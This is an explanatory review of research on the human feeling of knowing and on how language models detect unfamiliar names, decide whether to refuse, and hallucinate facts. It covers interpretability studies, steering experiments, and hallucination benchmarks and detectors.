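Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that each account is right about a different stage. In their model, the familiarity of the question produces a quick first feeling. People may give up at once if that feeling is weak, but if it is strong enough, they search their memory, and what they find then changes the feeling.

To test this, they wrote sets of four questions that separately varied how familiar the subject was and how many answers were possible. One set was about ballets.

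| | Few possible answers | Many possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar subject** | Who choreographed *Swan Lake*? | Who composed *Swan Lake*? |
| **Unfamiliar subject** | Who choreographed *The Legend of Joseph*? | Who composed *The Legend of Joseph*? |

Most people can name more composers than choreographers, so a question about a composer should bring more candidates to mind. Koriat and Levy-Sadot checked this with a separate group of students, who could list about seven members of the large categories in 40 seconds and two members of the small ones. On a scale of 1 to 10, students rated the familiar subjects at about 9 and the unfamiliar ones at about 3. The researchers also tried to make all four questions in a set equally hard, so all of them were very hard.

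Forty students then tried to answer the questions and judged their chances of picking the right answer from four options. They put their chances at 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. They scored about 29% and 27%, respectively, when guessing would give 25%. Familiarity increased their confidence by 16 percentage points but did not reliably improve their answers.

Having more possible answers also increased confidence, from 38% to 45% on average, mainly when the subject was familiar. This is strange if the feeling is a sensible estimate, since more candidates should make the right one harder to choose. In some experiments with word lists, people become less confident when a cue has more associated words, and Koriat and Levy-Sadot call the discrepancy a puzzle.

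Simply having an answer had the largest effect. Students put their chances at 77% when they had written one down, although only a quarter of those answers were correct, and at 37% when they had written nothing.

Direct access might still explain these results if people knew the answers slightly better for the questions they felt more confident about. Students did recall more answers to some types of question than others, despite the researchers' efforts to prevent this. But the same pattern appeared in eight sets of questions for which nobody recalled a correct answer, so it can't have depended on those differences.

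The model also predicts that familiarity should affect the feeling from the start, while the number of possible answers should matter only once people have had time to search. In two further experiments, students bet on whether they would get each question right in a later two-option test, gaining a point if they were right and losing one if they were wrong. Some had to decide immediately and others had to wait ten seconds. The table gives the percentage of questions they bet on.

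| Time before deciding | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject | Many possible answers | Few possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.7 seconds | 68% | 35% | 55% | 48% |
| About 2.2 seconds | 60% | 22% | 48% | 35% |
| 10 seconds | 70% | 28% | 57% | 40% |

Familiarity had a large effect at every delay, as predicted. But the number of possible answers also mattered at every delay, even when people took only 1.7 seconds to read the question and respond. After ten seconds, the number of answers mattered more for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones, which fits the model. People who answered at once showed no reliable sign of this pattern, but the difference between the immediate and delayed groups wasn't statistically significant either.

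Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that reading a question automatically activates some related information before any deliberate search. This is plausible, but they added it to the model after seeing the results. Decision times give some independent support for two separate influences. A familiar subject made people quicker to bet, while having many possible answers tended to slow their decisions whether or not they bet. The experiments are good evidence that familiarity and accessibility both contribute, but weaker evidence for the proposed order.

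A 1997 study by Schwartz and Smith adds to the doubt. They taught people about imaginary animals and later asked for the animals' names. Learning more about an animal made people more likely to report that its name was on the tip of their tongue, but only when the cue was unfamiliar. The two-stage model predicts a larger effect for familiar cues. Koriat and Levy-Sadot couldn't explain the discrepancy.

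Spehn and Reder (2000), in *The Unconscious Feeling of Knowing*, had already objected that this model gives early familiarity too small a role. Someone who sees 17 × 13 and gets no feeling of knowing may calculate the answer, 221, without first trying to remember it. For Spehn and Reder, the early feeling determines which method the person uses, often without the person noticing.

In one experiment, Reder asked people whether statements about a story were plausible. For one group, 80% of the plausible statements had appeared in the story, and for another only 20% had. The groups' response times showed that they differed in how readily they searched their memory for the exact statement, but participants reported no awareness of their strategies or of how often the statements had appeared. The early judgement of whether they know an answer can therefore affect what people do without their feeling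 anything, so "feeling" may be a misleading name for it.

### When the feeling misleads

Familiarity and knowledge usually go together in everyday life, because people who have often come across a subject have had more chances to learn about it and can say more about it when asked. Koriat and Levy-Sadot had to choose their questions carefully to separate familiarity from knowledge. Their students' poor predictions are good evidence of what causes the feeling of knowing, but they don't show how accurate that feeling is on ordinary questions.

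Arithmetic problems with a changed operation mislead people because the familiar parts belong to a different problem. Other questions mislead people because they bring wrong answers to mind more readily than right ones. When asked for the capital of Australia, for example, many people think of Sydney instead of Canberra. Psychologists call such questions deceptive. Koriat found that the feeling of knowing can be negatively correlated with recognition on these questions, which means that people who can't recall an answer can be more confident about the questions they are more likely to get wrong.

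One such question asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. None gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42% gave a wrong one, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer estimated their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average, but only 8% recognised it. When a different group was asked the same about the College of William and Mary, nobody answered, and people correctly felt that they didn't know. Both groups could have named plenty of states, but only Yale was familiar enough to prompt guesses.

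People also seem to use a lack of familiarity to decide quickly that they don't know something. In experiments that Koriat and Levy-Sadot review, researchers made questions more familiar without giving people the answers. Participants then took longer to say "don't know" and were more likely to say they knew.

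## How a model recognises a name and decides whether to answer

Some chatbots decline to answer questions about unfamiliar names. Asked where an obscure basketball player was born, one chatbot may reply that it has no information about him, while another names a city. The second chatbot may have failed to detect that the name was unfamiliar, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. To find out which, researchers have traced what happens inside models between reading a name and responding.

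### Splitting a hidden state into features

The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything on their own, so a sparse autoencoder writes the state as a sum of a few directions, each with its own strength. Training chooses the dictionary of directions that minimises

reconstruction error + λ × (number of active directions)

The reconstruction error is the squared distance between the hidden state and the sum, and λ is a fixed penalty for each direction whose strength is above zero.

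Suppose a hidden state contains only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3 × (1, 0) to 4 × (0, 1) reproduces the state exactly, with a penalty of 2λ. Using 5 × (0.6, 0.8) also reproduces it exactly, but the penalty is only λ, so training favours it. Researchers hope that a direction that can reconstruct so much of a state by itself represents a single concept.

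Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that show whether a model knows about the thing a name refers to. They took almost 35,000 basketball players, films, songs and cities from the database Wikidata. They had two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, finish sentences about them with facts such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They labelled a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, labelled it unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

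These labels mix familiarity with competence. A name that appeared often in training would count as unknown if the model got all the tested facts about it wrong, and a model could also guess some facts, such as a song's genre, without having seen the song in training. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say that they needed only a reasonable separation. But discarding the middle group removed many of the names that a model recognises but knows little about, so a feature that separates the two remaining groups could be tracking either familiarity or competence.

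For each feature, they calculated a separation score from the hidden state at the last token of the name:

separation score = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

A feature active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.75. For a feature that detects unknown names, the score is the unknown share minus the known share. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off.

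Some features worked for players but not for songs, so Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by its worst category and picked those with the highest scores. In the smaller model, the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-name feature was active on the real versions. All three words in "20 Angry Men" are common, so the unknown-name feature must respond to their combination and not only to rare words.

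Songs released after August 2024, the models' training cutoff, provide a test that doesn't depend on the labels. Ferrando and colleagues ran the titles of 283 such songs through both Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had found similar features.

| Model | Unknown-name feature active | Known-name feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
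| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |

The difference is in the expected direction for all three models, but in the Gemma models the unknown-name feature missed nearly half of the titles. Some of these misses may be harmless, since a new song can share its title with an old one.

The features might also track how predictable the name's tokens are, in which case they would add little information beyond perplexity. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's activity with the probability of the current token over a large body of web text, and called the correlations negligible. The highest was 0.067, for the known-name feature in Gemma 2 2B. But that feature was active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that rare can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies over all tokens, even if the two are closely related. If the feature were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the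 tokens it responds to are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than average. In Llama, however, the known-name feature's correlation was just 0.003, and Gemma 2 2B's unknown-name feature had none. Predictability may be part of what some of these features detect, but it can't explain all of them.

### From the name to the fact

A model that recognises a name still has to find the requested fact. It does this partly through attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and tokens with more weight contribute more to what the head copies.

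Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching to find the heads that matter for recalling facts. They ran a model on a question about a player it didn't know, replaced one hidden state or one head's output with its counterpart from a question about a player it did know, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the known player's team. In Gemma 2 2B, early heads gathered the parts of the name at its last token, and later heads copied facts about the person from there to the end of the question. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head in layer 18 promoted the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams, and one in layer 20 promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

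These fact-extracting heads gave more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Boosting the unknown-name feature reduced their attention to a name, even when the model knew the person, and boosting the known-name feature increased it. So recognition seems to affect how strongly a model looks up facts, as well as whether it answers. The evidence is less consistent in the larger Gemma model, where boosting the top unknown-name feature reduced attention significantly more than boosting a random feature in only one of ten comparisons, although boosting the second-best feature did so in nine.

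### From recognition to refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. They then tested whether the same features affected refusals in the chat versions, using 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Boosting the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B made it refuse almost every question. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. For example, the model normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it answered when they boosted the known-name feature.

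The boost added a vector about twice as long as the hidden state, which is far from normal operation. Their examples for Leo Barnhorst, a basketball player the model didn't know, show how the effect depends on strength. With no boost, the chatbot said he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it said it had no access to such details, and at 400 it said it couldn't find him. At 500, which is within the range used in the main test, it described him as a professional soccer player.

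Removing the feature is a better test of its normal role because it adds nothing to the hidden state. Ferrando and colleagues adjusted the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is good evidence that the unmodified chatbot uses that direction when it refuses. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, boosting the known-name feature didn't reduce refusals at all.

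The features had less influence on what the models said about their own knowledge. When asked yes-or-no questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", Gemma 2 2B generally leaned towards yes for unknown names. Boosting the features shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. Asking a chatbot whether it knows a name is therefore a poor substitute for examining its hidden states.

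Even a perfect name detector would miss questions where the model recognises the subject but doesn't know the detail being asked for. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for features at the end of the question, just before the answer began, using only questions that an older chatbot, Gemma 2B, had attempted. The best feature separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responded to statements that something was undisclosed or under investigation. This suggests that the model represents missing information more generally than name recognition does, though the feature was far from reliable at ranking answers.

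### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how the Anthropic chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder, in which features stand in for part of the model's computation. This let them graph which features strengthen or suppress others for a given question.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, it declined to say. Their attribution graph contained a group of features that they labelled "can't answer". These features are on by default because much of their input comes from features that are active whenever a person is talking to Claude. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened the "can't answer" features further.

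When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" group, and features for Jordan promoted "basketball". Claude needed both to answer correctly, because suppressing the refusal allowed an answer but did not supply the fact.

Declining by default is practical because there is no limit to the number of unfamiliar names. A model can't learn a feature for each one, but it can learn to detect the names it has seen in training and treat all others as unknown. The default probably comes from training as an assistant, since a base model is trained to continue any text, which does little to teach it to decline.

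Lindsey and colleagues tested the circuit by turning up the known-entity features or turning down the "can't answer" features. In both cases, Claude said quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. It had no fact about Batkin to recall, so this was a guess that the default had been suppressing.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, which was actually written by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to suppress the refusal, and then produced a plausible title because it couldn't recall one of his papers.

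Karpathy did work on image recognition, so the error has the same structure as placing Obama's birth in Chicago. It also shows that the circuit can fail because the question requires knowing a paper, but whether the model answers depends partly on the author's fame. People in Koriat and Levy-Sadot's experiments made a similar mistake when the familiarity of *Swan Lake* made them more confident that they could name its choreographer.

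Lindsey and colleagues caution that their interventions were unusually strong, that some had unexpected results, and that the circuit only partly explains how Claude decides whether to answer. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, which matters here because Ferrando and colleagues found that recognition affects attention. Still, the two groups used different tools on different companies' models, and both found features that detect known or unknown names and affect refusals. This makes it less likely that either result is an artefact of its method.

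### Degrees of familiarity

Many names appear only a few times in a model's training data, so they don't fit neatly into "known" or "unknown". In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Grzegorz Brzezinka measured familiarity on a scale instead. He chose 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, and divided each category into ten groups by a year of page views on Polish Wikipedia. He also invented 240 plausible Polish names with about as many tokens as the real ones.

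Brzezinka gave twelve models one-sentence questions in Polish, such as "Who is X?" He trained a probe on the hidden states at the last token of the question, before the model generated an answer, to distinguish the most popular names from the invented ones. He then used a rank correlation to check whether the probe's score rose with popularity across all the real names. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

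| Model family | Training | Correlation with popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik (four models) | Built for Polish | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| PLLuM (three models) | Existing models trained further on Polish text | 0.28 to 0.36 |
| Gemma-4 (two models) | Many languages | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 (three models) | Many languages | −0.01 to 0.11 |

Model size doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3's correlation rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion, while the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion, reached 0.35. Brzezinka also tested two of the models that PLLuM's developers had trained further on Polish text. That training raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The models before and after training have the same design and size, so comparing them gives much stronger evidence that exposure to Polish text matters than comparing model families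 does.

In the models with low correlations, the probe found a weaker distinction, between real and invented names. It separated the two in Gemma-4-12B with an AUROC of 0.87, even though its score barely rose with popularity. Some of this may come from how the names look, since a classifier given only the letters reached 0.79. The probe scored between 0.86 and 0.93 on the four largest models, one from each family, so the hidden states contain more than spelling, but much of the distinction can be made from spelling alone.

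The signal depends mostly on the name rather than the language of the question, at least in the Bielik models. Using an earlier set of names, Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one for the same names. A probe trained on one language kept at least 96% of its AUROC on the other when it had already seen the names. With new names, it kept 98% to 100% in the Bielik models but only 74% to 93% in the Gemma-4 models.

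Bielik-11B also answered correctly more often for more-viewed names. Another model, grading strictly, judged 6% of its answers correct for the least-viewed tenth of names and 68% for the most-viewed tenth. More popular people tend to appear in more text, which would raise both the model's familiarity with them and its ability to answer questions about them, so the two rising together doesn't show that one causes the other.

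### One signal, different policies

Of the four largest models, only Gemma-4-12B ever refused to answer. Bielik-11B, PLLuM-12B and Qwen3-14B each answered all 1,600 questions, including 400 about invented names, even though all three contained information that let the probe separate real names from invented ones.

Familiarity didn't fully explain Gemma-4-12B's refusals either. The model refused 62% of questions about invented names and 44% about real ones. Among the real names, the rate was between 52% and 64% for athletes, writers and musicians, but 3% for cities. Brzezinka attributes this difference to a policy of caution about people's biographies. A chatbot can therefore recognise a name and still decline the question because of its subject.

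The recognition features that Ferrando and colleagues found already existed in the base models, and chat training seems to have connected them to refusals. Gemma 2's developers included training examples that encouraged the model to refuse when it might otherwise invent something. Without this kind of training, a model may detect unfamiliar names and still answer questions about them.

To see whether familiarity could control Gemma-4-12B's refusals, Brzezinka averaged its hidden states over 42 well-known athletes, subtracted the average for 42 obscure and 42 invented ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction *d* pointing towards "familiar". At layer 30, he replaced each hidden state *h* with

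*h* + α × rms(*h*) × *d*

where rms(*h*), the square root of the average squared number in *h*, keeps the change in proportion to the hidden state. A positive α makes a name look more familiar to later layers, and a negative α makes it look less familiar. The table gives the share of questions that the model refused.

| Athletes | No steering | Towards familiar (α = 8) | Towards unfamiliar (α = −24) |
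|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure but real | 0.81 | 0.00 | Not reported |
| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | Not reported |

The refusal rate for obscure and invented athletes combined fell from 0.73 to zero, and the model then fluently made up biographies for all of them. Random directions of the same length garbled the text but never produced a refusal in Polish, so the result doesn't come merely from disturbing the model.

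The changes were much gentler than those of Ferrando and colleagues. Each hidden state in this model has 3,840 numbers, so the added vector is about 13% as long as the hidden state at α = 8 and about 39% at α = −24. But Brzezinka applied the change to every token as the model wrote, so the result doesn't show that the model normally uses familiarity at the end of the question to decide whether to answer.

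The refusals without steering give mixed evidence on that. Among well-known athletes, those the model refused to discuss tended to have low familiarity, and one familiarity measure predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.96. Among obscure and invented athletes, the same measure's AUROC was about 0.6, close to guessing. The model also refused more often for obscure real athletes than for invented ones. If greater familiarity always made the model more likely to answer, we would expect the opposite. However, each group had 42 names, so the difference may be due to chance.

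Brzezinka found a separate refusal direction at layer 44, almost at right angles to the familiarity direction. Pushing against it cut the refusal rate for unfamiliar athletes from 0.73 to 0.36. Pushing the other way added few refusals and had no effect on well-known athletes. Familiarity plausibly feeds into a later decision that also depends on other things, such as whether the question is about a person. Brzezinka notes that confirming this would require intervening only at the end of the question and testing on new names.

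He also estimated the familiarity direction from the same athletes he tested it on. In a check on hidden states alone, a direction built from some of the athletes separated the others just as well, so the direction probably doesn't depend on those particular names. But it may also reflect popularity, the look of a name and whether the person exists, since the two groups differed in all three.

### How often current models guess

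Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial chatbot's hidden states, but they can ask it hard questions and see whether it declines. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, introduced a test for this. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search. They are told that they should answer only if confident and that declining is better than being wrong.

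A grading model sorts the responses into four groups. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and saying that one isn't certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis then calculates

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

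The hallucination rate is meant to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. It leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right, 10 wrong and 5 partly right, and declines 25. Its hallucination rate is 25%, because it answered wrongly on 10 of the 40 questions it didn't get fully right. But only 10 of the 75 answers it gave, about 13%, were wrong.

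In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a harder version, leaving out questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The rates below for the first three models come from its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Artificial Analysis tested the two OpenAI models in November, and their rates come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

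| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 14% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Greater factual knowledge doesn't explain these differences. GPT-6.2 Astra answered the second-most questions correctly, after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

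The test's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, makes the trade-off easier to see. Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to 22 of the 32 questions per hundred that it didn't get right, a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Per hundred questions, it gave about nine fewer correct answers than Claude and seventeen fewer wrong ones.

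That comparison doesn't show which model is better at detecting what it doesn't know. Gemini may detect it more accurately, or it may just need more confidence before it answers, in which case it would have declined some questions it could have answered correctly. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero without recognising anything. To separate the two explanations, testers would have to make a model answer the questions it had declined and count how many it got right.

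A high hallucination rate can also be reasonable under the test's scoring. The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. Suppose it is 60% likely to be right on each of 50 questions and has no idea about another 50. If it answers the first 50 and declines the rest, it should get about 30 right and 20 wrong. Its hallucination rate is then 20/70, or 29%, even though it judged its chances perfectly.

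A model can guess less without answering fewer questions correctly. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four percentage points. The newer model may know more, which could hide some correct answers lost by declining more often. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been told to decline when unsure, so its 92% rate leaves a lot of room to improve just by changing when the model chooses to answer.

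Recognising names would be of limited use on this test, because many of the questions ask for a detail of a subject that models have read about at length. One asks which type of error JavaScript throws when a program tries to delete a property through the keyword "super". Every current model has seen an enormous amount of JavaScript, but that familiarity is weak evidence that it has learned this rule.

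## When a familiar subject gets a wrong answer

Language models usually answer questions about famous people and well-known films more accurately than questions about obscure ones. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this with about 14,000 questions, using monthly Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and whether the model answered correctly was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3, the strongest of the ten models they evaluated, and roughly 0.1 for one of the smallest.

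Popularity mattered much more for some questions than for others. Models were better at naming a film's director if the film was popular, but popularity made little difference when the question asked for a country, probably because models can often guess the country from the subject's name.

Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and GPT-3, which was much larger, got only 19%. The models seemed not to have stored most rare facts.

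When one of today's strongest models gets a fact wrong, it has often stored the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the answer, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed for 95% to 98% of the facts. Without the passage or any step-by-step reasoning, they still couldn't reliably recall 25% to 33% of the facts. The strongest models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, with a gap of only a few percentage points, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points.

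The size of the recall gap depends partly on how the tests were scored. A model counted as having stored a fact if it passed either of two tests, but as knowing it only if it answered all four recall questions correctly. If a model independently passed each question 90% of the time for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, it would know 66% of the popular facts and 41% of the rare ones, so a 10-point gap on single questions would become a 25-point gap. Still, a model that can complete the passage often can't answer a plain question about the same fact, so popularity now seems to predict how easily a model can recall a fact better than it predicts whether the model has stored it.

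A subject's popularity still matters when models write at length. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) found mixed results for the newer GPT-5.4. From the least to the most popular of three groups of subjects, the share of expected facts it gave rose from 34% to 47%, but the share of its statements that were correct fell from 69% to 62%. The model may have written more freely about more familiar subjects. DeepSeek V3.2 improved on both measures, so the drop doesn't occur in every model.

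### Estimating accuracy from a name

Page views are a crude measure of what a particular model has learned. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used the model's hidden states instead. They gave the model the phrase "This document describes" followed by a name, then averaged the hidden states at the name's last token from three layers about three-quarters of the way up. A simple probe called KEEN turned a weighted sum of the averaged values into a score between 0 and 1, which estimated the fraction of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

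KEEN was trained and tested on 3,472 subjects, with about five questions on each. Across six models, its scores correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 for page views. A perfect correlation was not possible, because accuracy on five questions is a noisy measure of what a model knows about a subject.

The comparison gives KEEN a slight advantage, because Gottesman and Geva trained it to predict accuracy but used raw page views. KEEN may also have learned which kinds of subject are easy. In one version of KEEN, the words that raised its score included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", and the models did know more than average about politicians, sports teams and films.

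A stronger test is to change what the model knows. Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects, one subject at a time. On average, accuracy on the chosen subject rose by 0.16 and its KEEN score rose by 0.18. The probe's score therefore rises when the model learns about a particular subject, and a preference for certain categories wouldn't explain that.

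The same training made the model worse at questions about other subjects. Gottesman and Geva picked out 85 subjects where KEEN failed because accuracy had dropped but the score had not. Average accuracy on these subjects had fallen from 0.50 to 0.24, while the average KEEN score had gone from 0.46 to 0.49. When they moved the hidden states for these names past most of the later layers, the model recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy. The information was still there, but the later layers no longer turned it into an answer, and a probe that reads only the name can't detect this kind of failure.

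### Famous athletes, wrong answers

KEEN's training target was accuracy, so its success doesn't show how far familiarity alone would go. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka measured familiarity and accuracy separately on the same names. He chose 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four categories: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each name he asked a one-sentence question in Polish and measured how concentrated the model's activity was just before it answered. If aᵢ is the activity of neuron i in a layer, then

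pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ²

concentration = Σ pᵢ²

If four neurons are equally active, each p is 1/4 and the concentration is 1/4. If only one is active, the concentration is 1. Brzezinka proposed that retrieving knowledge uses a small group of neurons, while making something up spreads the activity more widely.

For each model and category, he took the better of this measure and a closely related one, at whichever layer worked best. This procedure gave the AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for famous against invented names. Searching layers can produce a good score by luck, so for the athletes he repeated the search 10,000 times with shuffled labels. About 95% of those results were below 0.72.

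He then sampled five answers about each famous athlete and had Claude grade them. An athlete counted as fully correct only if all five answers passed.

| Bielik model | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Fully correct, strict grading | Fully correct, looser grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
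| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The models often identified the athlete correctly and then added something false, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. The looser grading counted major invented achievements as errors, but not omissions or answers cut off by the length limit. The strict grading counted those as failures too, along with any verdict the software couldn't read, so the looser counts are probably fairer. Accuracy rose steeply with model size under both methods, though the same family of models did all the grading.

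The smallest model's AUROC for recognising names was already close to the maximum, so the AUROC column can't show whether larger models recognise them any better. Yet the smallest model failed on 36 of the 42 famous athletes, even under the looser grading.

Brzezinka also tested whether a model's internal activity could predict which famous athletes it would get right, with inconsistent results. A probe on the largest model separated the 33 athletes the model got right from the other 9 with an AUROC of 0.93. A probe on the smallest model, which got 19 right under an even more lenient rule, reached only 0.58. With 42 names and many layers to choose from, a high score can easily come from chance. The largest model may have some usable signal of correctness, but there is too little data to establish it.

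The Bielik models almost never acted on their familiarity signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedge. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, although Gemma-4-12B often refused with the same prompt.

### Sorting the wrong answers

A false claim about Lewandowski could be entirely made up, or it could draw on something the model learned about him. Cheang and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by measuring how much each wrong answer depended on the subject's name.

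Researchers had two models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. For each answer, they blocked attention from the last token to the person's name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed.

Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the set of probabilities before blocking, Q the set after, and M the average of the two, then

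JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and about 0.69 if the two sets of probabilities have no overlap. Suppose a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.9 as Obama's birthplace and "Honolulu" 0.1, and blocking his name swaps these probabilities. The divergence is then about 0.37. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name only lowers "Portland" from 0.3 to 0.2, and the remaining probability stays on one other city, the divergence is about 0.007.

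Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

That percentage depends on a fairly demanding cut-off, which is how much correct answers rely on the name on average. Many correct answers must fall below that average, and a wrong answer that relied on the name just as much as they did would count as unassociated. The unassociated group therefore probably includes some errors that draw on real knowledge of the person.

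Popularity changed the mix of errors considerably. The table gives the share of LLaMA's answers in the lowest and highest of three popularity groups.

| Subject's popularity | Correct | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Accuracy rose from 5% in the least popular group of subjects to 52% in the most popular, as Mallen and colleagues would have predicted. Cheang and colleagues nevertheless write that associated hallucinations contradict the earlier link between popularity and hallucination. Popularity does not predict which of the answers that rely on the subject's name are wrong. Associated hallucinations made up 14 of every 66 such answers, or 21%, in the most popular group and about 1 in 6 in the least popular, although rounding makes the second figure very rough. As subjects become more popular,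 the model makes far fewer wild guesses, but there is no sign that the answers it bases on the name become more reliable.

Next, Cheang and colleagues tested whether common detection methods could separate correct answers from each kind of error. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Against associated hallucinations | Against unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
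| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Subject's page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

All five signals work well on guesses about people the model barely knows. But on errors that draw on real associations, answer probability and page views do no better than chance, and the probes do only somewhat better.

An overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose a detector had an AUROC of 0.69 on associated hallucinations and 0.93 on unassociated ones. If 16% of errors were associated, as in LLaMA's answers, its overall AUROC would be 0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93, or about 0.89. That figure alone would give readers little reason to suspect that the detector was much worse at catching associated hallucinations.

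### Is the result built into the labels?

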